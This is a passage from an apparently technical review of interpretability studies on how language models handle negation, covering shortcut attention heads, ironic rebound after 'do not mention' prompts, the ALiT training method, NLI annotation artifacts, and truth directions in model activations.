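Something in the later attention layers evidently favours "frog" even when the prompt has ruled it out. Damage to the model from blocking attention can't explain these results, because it would make the choice between "frog" and "dog" more random and bring negative accuracy towards 50 per cent, but every model ended up well above that. Positive accuracy also stayed close to normal, so the models could still answer the original prompts without the blocked attention.

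The sizes of the gains are less certain, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the gains. With 28 to 42 layers to choose from, some of the improvement could be luck. The prompts are also not fully independent, since they come from only 162 questions, each in four templates. The gains of 17 points for Llama and 21 for Mistral are probably too large for luck to explain, but the gains of about 8 points for the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the rest would settle this.

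Even with the best choice of layer for blocking attention, the models ranked the wrong answer higher on about a third of the negated prompts. Late attention therefore can't be the only cause of their errors, unless harmful heads also work in earlier layers, where the same kind of blocking would remove useful information about the negation.

Zhou and colleagues also read the answer from intermediate layers with the logit lens, which skips all the later layers. This helped less than blocking attention in every model. Llama's negative accuracy rose only to 53.6 per cent, and its best layer was 30, almost at the end. One likely reason is that reading the answer early skips the MLP layers that make words such as "dog" more likely, while blocking attention leaves them in place.

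Zhou and colleagues call the harmful components shortcut heads, because they appear to rely on which words commonly occur together. "Frog" is a good guess after "amphibian" in most text, since most mentions of amphibians aren't negated. BERT may have answered "talk" to "Talk? Birds can ___" for a similar reason. However, the experiment blocks all the heads in a layer together, so it doesn't identify individual shortcut heads or show that they only follow associations.

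### When the preference appears in training

The six models had no training in following instructions, so the preference for the original answer must come from their initial training on text. To see when it develops, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in that training. Negative accuracy fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off, and was 54.0 per cent in the finished model.

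The early fall is the best evidence that a score near 50 per cent can hide a systematic preference. The drop suggests that OLMo 2 first learned to choose "frog" despite the negation, as with NeQA, where scores also declined during training. Its score then returned towards 50 per cent because it applied "not" correctly on some questions and failed to on others, rather than because it went back to guessing.

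The OLMo 2 results also show that a model can respond to "not" while its answers get worse, since Zhou and colleagues found OLMo 2 sensitive to negation from an early stage. The association between "amphibian" and "frog" apparently grew faster at first than the effect of "not". The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which components changed, so it is unclear whether late attention heads caused the early decline. Blocking late attention in the saved versions would test this.

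### Does "do not mention X" make X more likely?

The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has to name amphibians to exclude them. Perhaps naming something, even to negate it, is enough to make a model output it. People who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open language models.

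Their prompts introduce a topic, forbid a word and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The team measured how likely "sheep" was as the next word, compared with its average probability after the longest continuations:

rebound = log₂ p(X after this text) − average log₂ p(X after the longest texts)

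If the probability is 1 in 64 soon after the instruction and 1 in 1,024 after a long text (invented values), the rebound is 4 bits. Mann and colleagues found a rebound immediately after the instruction in most of the models. It was usually strongest when the intervening text was about the topic and weakest when that text was repetitive. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

These results don't show that "not" makes a word more likely. Models often repeat words they have recently seen, so "sheep" should be more likely soon after any mention of sheep than 1,000 tokens later. The study's neutral condition doesn't isolate the effect of "not", because it omits the whole instruction, including the mention of sheep. The study would also need a condition that mentions sheep without "not", such as "Do mention sheep".

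Mann and colleagues also switched off each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. About 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The heads that raised the forbidden word most were in layers 12 to 17, while those that lowered it most were in layers 8 to 13. Layer 17 is close to the layer where blocking attention helped Zhou and colleagues most in Llama 3.1, which also has 32 layers. But a head that copies any recently mentioned word would raise "sheep" with or without the prohibition, so this is only weak evidence that some heads work against negation in particular.

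Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to making the missing comparison. They gave Llama 3.1-8B matched prompts that asked for a concept, forbade it, or didn't mention it, then trained linear classifiers to detect the concept in the model's activations. Detection scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade it, and much lower when it didn't mention it. Under the strong version of the white bear effect, scores would be highest when the prompt forbade the concept, but Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't consistently find this.

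The model's writing didn't show a rebound either. The model used the concept's name in 48.3 per cent of its texts when asked to include it, in 10.0 per cent when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may overstate how well the model complied, because the study excluded texts with forbidden words from its analyses of prohibition, and it isn't clear whether the count was made before or after they were excluded. Texts written under the prohibition were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than texts written when the prompt didn't mention it.

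One head in layer 14 attended more to the concept's name when the concept was forbidden than when it was requested. This is consistent with a rebound, but also with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Layer 14 is also at the centre of the attention layers that help Llama 3.1 with negated prompts.

Forbidding a word also differs from denying a claim, since a model can obey "Do not mention Madrid" without treating any statement about Madrid as false. Together, the two studies suggest that mentioning a concept makes it more available and that "not" only partly reverses this. They give little reason to think that "not" usually makes the concept more available than a plain mention would.

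### A correction that is present but too small

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" can't be copying the word from the prompt, because the prompt doesn't mention Madrid. Yoon and colleagues therefore asked how the components that normally change the answer behave when the model fails to change it. Those components might not respond to "not" at all, or they might respond more weakly than usual and correct the answer too little.

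A comparison of successes and failures in Gemma 3-12B used 1,272 prompt pairs from PopQA and RippleEdits. In head 13 of layer 31, one of the retrieval heads, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successes, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures. Attention started at a similar level in both groups, so the main difference was how far it fell.

That comparison could reflect other differences between the successful and failed questions, so Yoon and colleagues also intervened in 606 cases where Gemma had repeated its original answer. They removed what five retrieval heads took from words such as "Spain", doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 selected MLP neurons, or did both. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Gemma and three other models, each tested on its own failures, still gave the original answer.

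| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

Without an intervention, every figure would be 100 per cent. In Gemma 3-12B, the combined intervention reduced repetition by 40.9 percentage points more than making the same changes to random components. Strengthening changes that the model already makes can therefore prevent many of its failures.

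The difference in attention between 8.6 and 17.2 per cent is a clear sign of whether Gemma 3-12B will succeed, but removing the information from "Spain" in all five heads changed only about 5 per cent of the failed answers. Most of the improvement came from the neurons. Head 13's attention may therefore be more an indicator of how strongly the model has responded to "not" than a cause of the failures.

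The diagnosis is in one sense bound to be right, because if a model repeats "Madrid", whatever worked against "Madrid" wasn't strong enough. The informative finding is that the components from the successful cases still respond in the failures, and that amplifying their response often changes the answer. But Yoon and colleagues chose the neurons because their changes favour the alternative over the original answer, so doubling those changes should push against "Madrid" whatever caused the failure. The repetition rate also doesn't distinguish a suitable new answer, such as "Paris", from nonsense. In all four models, more than half of the failures remained even after the combined intervention.

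### Training a model to amplify its own change

If the response to "not" points in the right direction but is too small, training a model to make a larger version of the same response should help. Yoon and colleagues developed a method that does this, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the logits that the untrained model gives to the first token of the answer, with and without the negation, and extends the difference between them:

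target = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

With β = 1, the target equals the model's normal logits on the negated prompt. Larger values exaggerate the effect of the negation. For each prompt pair, ALiT uses the smallest β that puts some other token above the original answer by a required margin. That margin is the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the original prompt, so it is larger when the model was more confident.

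For example, suppose the logits are 9 for "Madrid" and 5 for "Paris" without "not", and 7 and 6 with it. "Madrid" originally leads by 4, and "not" narrows that lead by 3. "Paris" must therefore end up 4 ahead, so the gap has to move by 8, which requires β = 8/3, or about 2.7. The target logits are about 3.7 for "Madrid" and 7.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 12 and "not" had changed the logits by the same amounts, the original lead would have been 7 and β would have had to be about 4.7.

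The target depends entirely on which words the model already scores higher or lower in response to "not", and doesn't specify a correct alternative. If this response didn't favour suitable answers, exaggerating it would teach the model to give unsuitable ones. ALiT also can't correct a response that moves in the wrong direction, and β stays at 1 in such cases. The upper limit on β is 20.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 prompt pairs from PopQA, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the original prompts. They compared ALiT with three existing methods, which used the same prompts and the same kind of penalty:

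- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative, which Yoon and colleagues took from another question of the same type.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer without specifying what should replace it.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer more strongly than it did before.

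The table shows how often each version changed its answer, how often the new answer was of the right kind, and how varied the answers were. Diversity is 100 minus the percentage of answers in each category that match the most common one. Figures before the slash are for new questions from PopQA, and those after it are for the other five datasets.

| Method | Answer change (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Diversity |
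|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |

All four methods made the model change its answer much more often, so the increase alone isn't strong evidence for the diagnosis behind ALiT. A more revealing result is that only about half of the new answers after unlikelihood training and DPO were of the right kind. Unlikelihood training makes "Madrid" less likely but doesn't favor other cities as replacements. DPO gives the model an alternative, but the model can satisfy the objective by lowering the probability of "Madrid" far enough, without making the alternative its top choice.

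After fine-tuning, the model still gave the right kind of answer, but with almost no variety. On PopQA, one answer typically made up 92 per cent of the responses in a category. This may be partly because Yoon and colleagues drew the training answers at random, which teaches the model to spread its probability over many candidates. Because the model then always outputs the most probable token, a slight advantage for one candidate could make it the answer almost every time.

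ALiT largely avoided both problems. Its targets came from the model's own response to "not", so the high share of suitable answers suggests that this response already pointed towards reasonable alternatives. Average performance on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7 per cent, and accuracy on the original questions hardly changed.

However, the success doesn't establish that a weak correction was the original problem. A model that had treated "not" as a typing error might have learned from PopQA to act on the word, which would also help on the other datasets. The comparison also doesn't include a version of ALiT with the same β for every question, so it can't show whether adjusting β for confidence made a difference. The results come from a single model.

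Strengthening the model's response to "not", as ALiT does, helps it reject the original answer, but much less when that answer is also its favourite, the one it tends to give under negation. ALiT raised the rate of answer change from 53.2 to 67.1 per cent when the original answer wasn't the favourite, but only from 34.2 to 40.2 per cent when it was. Both of the resulting rates are well below ALiT's overall rates, so this comparison must weight the questions differently or cover a different set. Fine-tuning raised the rate for other answers to 94.8 per cent but lowered it for favourites to 18.8 per cent, as one would expect if the model had learned to give the same few answers more often.

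### Do the two diagnoses conflict?

Yoon and colleagues distinguish their diagnosis from that of Zhou and colleagues, in which a separate mechanism overrides a correction that works. In Yoon's account, the correction itself can be too weak or can favour the answer that the model should exclude.

The two explanations often fit the same outcome. Suppose support for "Madrid" gives it a lead of 6 points and the correction takes away 5. "Madrid" wins by 1 point, and either too much support or too little correction could explain why. Removing 2 points of support would change the answer, as would adding 2 points to the correction. Each team showed that its own remedy works in some cases, which doesn't rule out the other team's explanation.

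The same component could fit both accounts. When Gemma 3-12B fails, head 13 in layer 31 still gives 17.2 per cent of its attention to words such as "Spain". Yoon and colleagues would call this an insufficient reduction in retrieval, but the head also promotes an associated answer despite the negation, as a shortcut head would. The head is about two thirds of the way through the network, within the range of depths where blocking attention worked best in Zhou's six models.

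The accounts differ over how much the late attention heads matter. In Llama 3.1, Zhou and colleagues blocked every head from layer 17 onwards, which corrected about a third of the failures after subtracting any new errors it caused. Yoon and colleagues removed the information from "Spain" in only five heads, which corrected at most 3 per cent of failures in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. These results don't directly contradict each other, because other heads may have compensated for the five that Yoon and colleagues changed. The tasks and scoring also differed. Only Yoon's questions require the model to recall the excluded answer, and success in Zhou's test only requires the model to rank one chosen word above another.

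A fairer comparison would block all attention to "Spain" from the middle layers onwards in Yoon's failed cases. If most of the repetitions disappeared, late retrieval would be the main obstacle, and the five heads would have been too few. If the model still answered "Madrid", support for that answer must have reached the final position earlier or come from the MLP layers, and a stronger correction would be the more promising remedy.

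Neither team has explained why models repeat their more confident answers more often. The retrieval heads may support the original answer more strongly when negation later fails. Yoon and colleagues tested this by removing the information that the heads draw from words such as "Spain" in the original prompts and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. In Gemma 3-12B, the average fall was 0.084 for questions where negation later succeeded and 0.047 where it failed. The difference was within the margin of error, as it was in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma 3-4B, the heads gave clearly less support in the failures, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The extra confidence must therefore come from elsewhere in the network, or from retrieval heads that the test left out.

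## Can a model work out that one statement contradicts another?

Checking a claim against a text, unlike choosing a word such as "Madrid" or "frog", requires the model to decide whether the text makes the claim true, makes it false or leaves it open. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). Each item in an NLI dataset pairs a text (the premise) with a claim (usually called the hypothesis) and has the label "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

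Some models are good at recognizing when one simple sentence contradicts another. Doan and colleagues found subspaces in two open models that control whether the models answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and argue that the models compare the polarities of sentences about the same event. The researchers looked inside the models because a model can give a correct label with a poor explanation.

### When "not" gives the label away

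To build SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one claim for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the claims alone. It correctly labelled 67 per cent of SNLI and about 53 per cent of MNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35 per cent of the time.

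Negation was one of the clues. Many workers wrote a contradiction by denying something in the caption, so "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly predicted the label "contradiction". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every claim in its data that contained "nobody is" had this label. However, negation words are too rare to explain most of the 67 per cent.

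In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) inspected 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and found that removing the negation would leave the label unchanged in about half of those from SNLI and MNLI. They then added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the claim or both in 500 pairs from each dataset, and labelled the results by hand. After training on SNLI, RoBERTa was right on 91.6 per cent of the original test pairs but only 51.9 per cent of the new ones. Always choosing the most common label would have been right on 56.5 per cent of the new pairs. For MNLI, accuracy fell from 87.9 to 66.7 per cent, and extra training on the new pairs raised it by only about 3 points.

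The new pairs needed hand labels because adding "not" doesn't simply swap entailment and contradiction. "Two people are working on computers" entails that they are near the computers. If they are not working on computers, they could be near them or somewhere else, so the label becomes "neutral".

### Reversing a relation between words

An early attempt to look inside a model on this task used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. If the children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, found that BERT, after training on SNLI, labelled 94.4 per cent of such pairs correctly without "not" and 2.2 per cent with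 it. BERT was evidently labelling the negated pairs as if "not" were absent. Further training on negated pairs raised its accuracy on them to 90.0 per cent, even for words it hadn't seen in negated training pairs.

A simple procedure solves these pairs. It finds which word is more general, then reverses the result if there is a "not". To test whether BERT did something similar, Geiger and colleagues took its activations at the changed word and swapped them between examples about 7 million times. The largest group they found in which every swap had the predicted effect contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. A group that large would almost never arise by chance, but this one covers less than 4 per cent of the data. Larger groups may exist, because the search was not exhaustive and covered all pairs of examples at only one location in the network.

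*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* found its perfect DAS alignment, which could be decomposed into word identities, on this same task. That alignment also included a variable for "not". Both studies used a BERT model trained on this task, so neither shows what a general-purpose model does without such training.

### Same event, same polarity

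Doan and colleagues studied general-purpose models whose weights they left unchanged. Their Polarity Composition Hypothesis breaks the judgement into two questions: do the premise and the claim describe the same event, and do they have the same polarity? Let p be the polarity of the premise and c that of the claim, each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Let m be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The hypothesis is that the verdict depends on

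r = m × p × c

where +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "unknown". With the premise "John did not visit PlaceA", p is −1, and three claims give three verdicts:

| Claim | c | p × c | m | r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | true |
| John visited PlaceB | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

The product p × c, which the paper calls relative polarity, is +1 when the polarities agree and −1 when they disagree. As with "not" and the capital of Spain, adding together separate scores for the two sentences can't give this product, because the effect of a "not" in one sentence depends on the polarity of the other.

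### Seven models judge John's travels

The researchers gave the models one or three premises and a claim, and asked for T (true), F (false) or U (unknown). They compared the scores of these three letters as the next token, so the models couldn't reason in writing first. The table shows percentage accuracy when a single premise described the same event as the claim, when it described a different event, and when one of three premises described the same event.

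| Model | Same event | Different event | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1-8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Three models scored above 85 per cent on all three tests. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to nearly everything, which is correct about half the time when the events match. This may be partly due to the answer format, since the tests used a single prompt template without worked examples. In Llama 3.1, switching the matching premise between affirmative and negative still moved the gap between the scores for "true" and "false" in the right direction in 75.5 per cent of cases.

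The three-premise test also checks whether a model uses the relevant premise. In Qwen3-8B, adding or removing "not" in the premise that matched the claim moved the true/false gap by 14.29 on average, 37 times as much as the same change in one of the other two premises (0.39). In Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. These models therefore don't just count the negations in the prompt, because an extra "not" in an irrelevant premise would then reverse the verdict. The relevant premise was easy to identify, though, because the other two shared no name, verb or place with the claim. In the single-premise test, some mismatched events were harder to distinguish from the claim because they differed only in the place or the person. Both models still favoured "unknown" on average for every type of mismatch.

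### Telling polarity from a copied verdict

Doan and colleagues then used DAS to look for subspaces that carry the polarity of the claim, the polarity of the premise, relative polarity and event matching. They ran it only on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini because it takes a lot of compute. They searched every second layer at two positions, the last token of the claim and the position where the model outputs its answer.

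A swap can produce the predicted verdict by transferring the wrong variable, so the researchers used several kinds of source prompt, all describing matching events. In the base prompt, both sentences are affirmative and the verdict is "true". The table shows what that verdict should become after a swap, depending on which variable the subspace carries.

| Source prompt | Claim polarity | Premise polarity | Relative polarity or verdict |
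|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the claim only | false | true | false |
| "not" in the premise only | true | false | false |
| "not" in both | false | false | true |

Each row alone fits two of the three explanations, but the full columns differ. Further controls insert the polarity from a prompt whose verdict is "true" or "false" into a base prompt with mismatched events. The base verdict should remain "unknown", but it would change if the subspace copied the source prompt's verdict. The controls for event matching include source prompts whose verdict is the opposite of the one the swap should produce.

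The interchange accuracy in the next table is the lowest score among these controls, in per cent, at the best layer for each variable.

| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim polarity | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Premise polarity | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
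| Event matching | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |

At the end of the claim, both models have fairly distinct representations of the two polarities. By the answer position, these representations are hard to isolate, but the subspace for relative polarity still works almost perfectly. This is consistent with the models reading each sentence's polarity and later keeping mainly the result of the comparison.

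The scores above 99 per cent for relative polarity could also reflect the verdict. When the events match, agreement in polarity always means "true" and disagreement always means "false", so the controls can't separate relative polarity from the verdict, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. The lower scores for claim and premise polarity are better evidence that the models represent what goes into the comparison.

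The subspaces each have 64 dimensions, which gives the search a lot of freedom. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports that DAS could partly steer even an untrained network if its hidden layer was far wider than its input. Doan and colleagues reduced the risk of a similarly misleading result by testing on events they had kept out of the search. They also repeated the search with 16 to 512 dimensions, and the same layer of the four they tried scored best each time. Changing the number of dimensions barely affected the scores for relative polarity, but it changed those for the separate polarities by up to 22.6 points.

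To check whether the models need these subspaces, the researchers replaced the values in each one with values from random test prompts. For the two polarities at the end of the claim, this reduced accuracy by 36 to 50 percentage points more than doing the same to a random subspace. For relative polarity, the difference was 50 to 64 points. The effect depended on the value inserted, so general damage doesn't explain it. When the inserted polarity came from a different event but had the same value as the original, accuracy stayed between 88 and 98 per cent. When it had the opposite value, the models gave the opposite verdict in 77 to 95 per cent of cases.

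### Combining the match with the polarity

If event matching determines whether polarity affects the verdict, changing both variables should turn "unknown" into a definite verdict. Doan and colleagues started from prompts with mismatched events. They replaced the matching subspace with that of a prompt whose events matched, and the relative-polarity subspace with that of another mismatched prompt. The verdict for that last prompt was also "unknown", so it supplied no "true" or "false" verdict to copy. In Qwen3-8B, the two swaps together produced the intended "true" in 98.5 per cent of cases and the intended "false" in 92.3 per cent. Neither swap alone produced the intended verdict in more than 3 per cent of cases. In Phi-4 Mini, the two swaps together produced the intended "true" in 92.3 per cent of cases and the intended "false" in 62.8 per cent.

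The two subspaces clearly interact, but another test makes it less certain what the second one carries when the events don't match. In this test, the base prompts had matching events, and the researchers swapped only relative polarity. The table shows how often the swap had the expected effect in Qwen3-8B at the end of the claim.

| Events in the source prompt | Same relative polarity: verdict should stay (%) | Opposite relative polarity: verdict should flip (%) |
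|---|---|---|
| Match | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Don't match | 11.0 | 99.9 |

With a mismatched source, the swap nearly always flipped the verdict, even when it should have left it unchanged. The 99.9 per cent in the second row is therefore not a success, because the subspace wasn't transferring agreement or disagreement. This may be partly because training included mismatched sources only with the opposite relative polarity, so the search could have learned to flip the verdict whenever the source events didn't match. A different subspace might transfer agreement and disagreement correctly. Or the models may never compare the polarities of unrelated events, since they don't need to.

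### "Failed to" and natural sentences

All of these subspaces came from sentences with "did not". Doan and colleagues reused them, without searching again, on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". Inserting relative polarity from a "did not" prompt into a prompt with another form had the intended effect in at least 98.3 per cent of cases, even for "failed to", which contains no negation word.

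The subspace may encode the verdict, and "false" could look the same inside the model however a sentence expressed the negation, so this result is not strong evidence that different cues share a signal. The subspaces for the separate polarities provide a stricter test, and their results are weaker. For claims with "failed to", interchange accuracy was 66.9 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 59.9 per cent in Phi-4 Mini, the lowest of the six forms in both models. The models seem to represent "failed to" in partly the same way as "did not", which bears on a question that Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiments left open.

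To test more natural text, the researchers used 155 groups of four MNLI examples, following Hossain and colleagues. Each group contains every combination of an affirmative or negated premise with an affirmative or negated claim. They kept only groups in which the answer is "true" when the premise and claim are both affirmative or both negated, and "false" when just one is negated. This excludes pairs like the one about people near computers. Qwen3-8B judged 80.2 per cent of the examples correctly but got all four right in 54.8 per cent of the groups. For Phi-4 Mini, the corresponding figures were 54.8 and 18.1 per cent.

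The relative-polarity subspace transferred well to natural sentences at the answer position, where swaps that should have reversed the preference between "true" and "false" did so in 91.4 per cent of cases in Qwen3-8B and 84.6 per cent in Phi-4 Mini. At the end of the claim, the figures were only 41.4 and 62.0 per cent. The subspace therefore transfers best close to the verdict, and there is much weaker evidence that the models compare natural sentences in the same way as invented ones. Setting the subspace at the end of the claim to zero still reduced the effect of polarity on the verdict far more than removing a random one, so it plays some role in natural text.

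Matching was also less reliable here. In Qwen3-8B, inserting a mismatch at the answer position changed a definite verdict to "unknown" in 77.9 per cent of cases, while inserting a match changed "unknown" to a definite verdict in 63.9 per cent. In the invented sentences, two events match if they have the same person, verb and place. Natural sentences can describe the same event in different words, so recognising a match may be harder than comparing polarities.

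### Contradictions that the hypothesis misses

The formula covers only some of the ways sentences can conflict. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the two have different subjects, so m is 0 and the formula gives "unknown". The experiments don't test quantifiers such as "no one" or "all", or differences in the scope of a negation. They also allow at most one premise to match the claim, so they can't show what a model does when the premises contradict each other. Many contradictions contain no negation cue. In SNLI, workers often contradicted a caption about an activity such as running by writing that the person was sleeping, and the formula has no step for recognising that someone can't do both at once.

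Within these limits, Doan and colleagues provide causal evidence that two models represent whether a claim agrees with a matching sentence in the prompt, or at least the resulting verdict. "False" here means that the claim contradicts the prompt. Because the events are invented, the experiments don't show whether a model that answers "false" also represents the claim as false when its stored knowledge supports the claim.

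## Does a model represent a denied claim as false, or only as different text?

The "not" in "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" could make the text differ from a fact a model has stored, make a different answer such as "Paris" more likely, or lead the model to mark a claim as false. In Llama 3.1-8B, the early layers mostly track whether the names in a sentence belong together, and the middle layers mostly track whether the whole sentence is true. There is much less evidence that models use the middle-layer signal when they process a denial.

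### What each account predicts

Under the mismatch account, a model compares the text with its stored facts and detects each difference. "Paris" in place of "Madrid" is one difference, and an added "not" is another. Under the preference account, "not" only changes which word the model would write next, through the attention heads and MLP neurons studied by Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. Under the falsity account, the model computes whether a claim is true and stores the result in some internal state.

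| Sentence | Differences from the stored fact | Does the model prefer this ending? | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | 0 | yes | true |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | 1 | no | false |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | 1 | if "not" has too little effect | false |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | 2 | if "not" has enough effect | true |

The last sentence separates the accounts best. It is true, so under the falsity account it should resemble the first sentence. Under the mismatch account it should resemble the first sentence even less than the two false ones do, because differences add up. The preference account predicts that the model will treat "Paris is not" as the more normal sentence only when "not" has made "Paris" the preferred answer.

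The falsity account has two versions, depending on whether the model marks claims as true or false based on its stored knowledge or on the text. If it uses the text, it would mark the claim inside the sentence as false in both denied sentences and as true in both affirmed ones. A detector for "not" would produce the same pattern, so only the model's handling of later text can distinguish the two. For example, after a denial that Madrid is Spain's capital, a model that marks the claim as false should assign a lower probability to Spain's parliament meeting in Madrid.

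Moving an activation toward "true" along a truth direction should make the model more likely to judge both affirmed and denied sentences true. Strengthening the link between "Paris" and "Spain" should make it more likely to judge "Paris is the capital of Spain" true but, if the model takes account of "not", less likely to judge "Paris is not the capital of Spain" true. Changing the scores of "Madrid" and "Paris" as next words need not affect the model's verdicts on finished sentences.

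A researcher could also edit the stored fact so that the model takes Paris to be Spain's capital. Under the falsity account, all four verdicts should reverse. Under the mismatch account, the model should still treat "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as wrong, even though the edited fact makes it right, because the sentence differs from that fact in both the city and the word "not".

### One direction for the sentence, another for the claim inside it

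Researchers usually look for a truth direction by giving a model short statements, recording the residual stream at the last token of each, and training a classifier to separate true statements from false. Azaria and Mitchell trained such a classifier on affirmative statements in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that it had learned something other than truth.

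Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They took statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and made a negated version of each. They then approximated the activations in layer 12 of Llama 3-8B with the equation

activation ≈ μ + t·G + t·p·P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors G and P are the same for all topics, and μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity.

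The product t·p is +1 if the claim would be true without "not" and −1 if it would be false. "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false (t = −1) and negated (p = −1), so its product is +1. G encodes the truth of the whole sentence, while P encodes the truth of the claim inside it. A stored association between "Madrid" and "Spain" would be enough to produce P. μ captures the presence of "not", since it has separate values for affirmative and negated statements.

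A model that only added up differences from stored facts would therefore need only μ and P, and G would be zero. But Bürger and colleagues found a clear G. To measure how well G and P each separate true from false statements, they used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. G scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

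Training on negated statements also improved the separation of true from false sentences containing "and" or "or". This is hard to explain by counting differences, because "The city of Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam" is true even though it wrongly pairs Malacca with Vietnam.

### Why a classifier can get denials backwards

The equation shows what happens to a classifier that has seen only affirmative statements. With p = +1, true statements lie at μ + G + P and false ones at μ − G − P. The simplest classifier uses the direction between the two averages, G + P. If G and P are at right angles, an affirmative statement's score, measured from its own average, is

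(G + P) · t(G + P) = t(|G|² + |P|²)

For a negated statement, p = −1, so the score is

(G + P) · t(G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

Suppose G has length 1 and P has length 2. True affirmative statements score 5 and false ones −5, so the classifier labels them correctly. But true negated statements score 1 − 4 = −3 and false ones +3, so it would label "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as true. If the lengths were equal, all negated statements would score 0, and if G were longer than P, the classifier would label them correctly.

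A classifier can thus fail on negated statements even though the model has a direction that represents whether they are true. It can also succeed when P is large, as long as G is larger. Other training methods find somewhat different directions, but comparing |G| with |P| is a good guide to the published results.

### The balance shifts between layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at every layer of Llama 3.1-8B. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, G dominated and P's share was shrinking.

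If G and P are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. The ratio at layer 7 is then 3.8 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 of the worked example, so a classifier trained on affirmative statements should get negated ones backwards at that layer. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal. Their classifier was nearly perfect from layer 4 on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but its AUROC on the negated versions was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. It worked on both in the middle layers.

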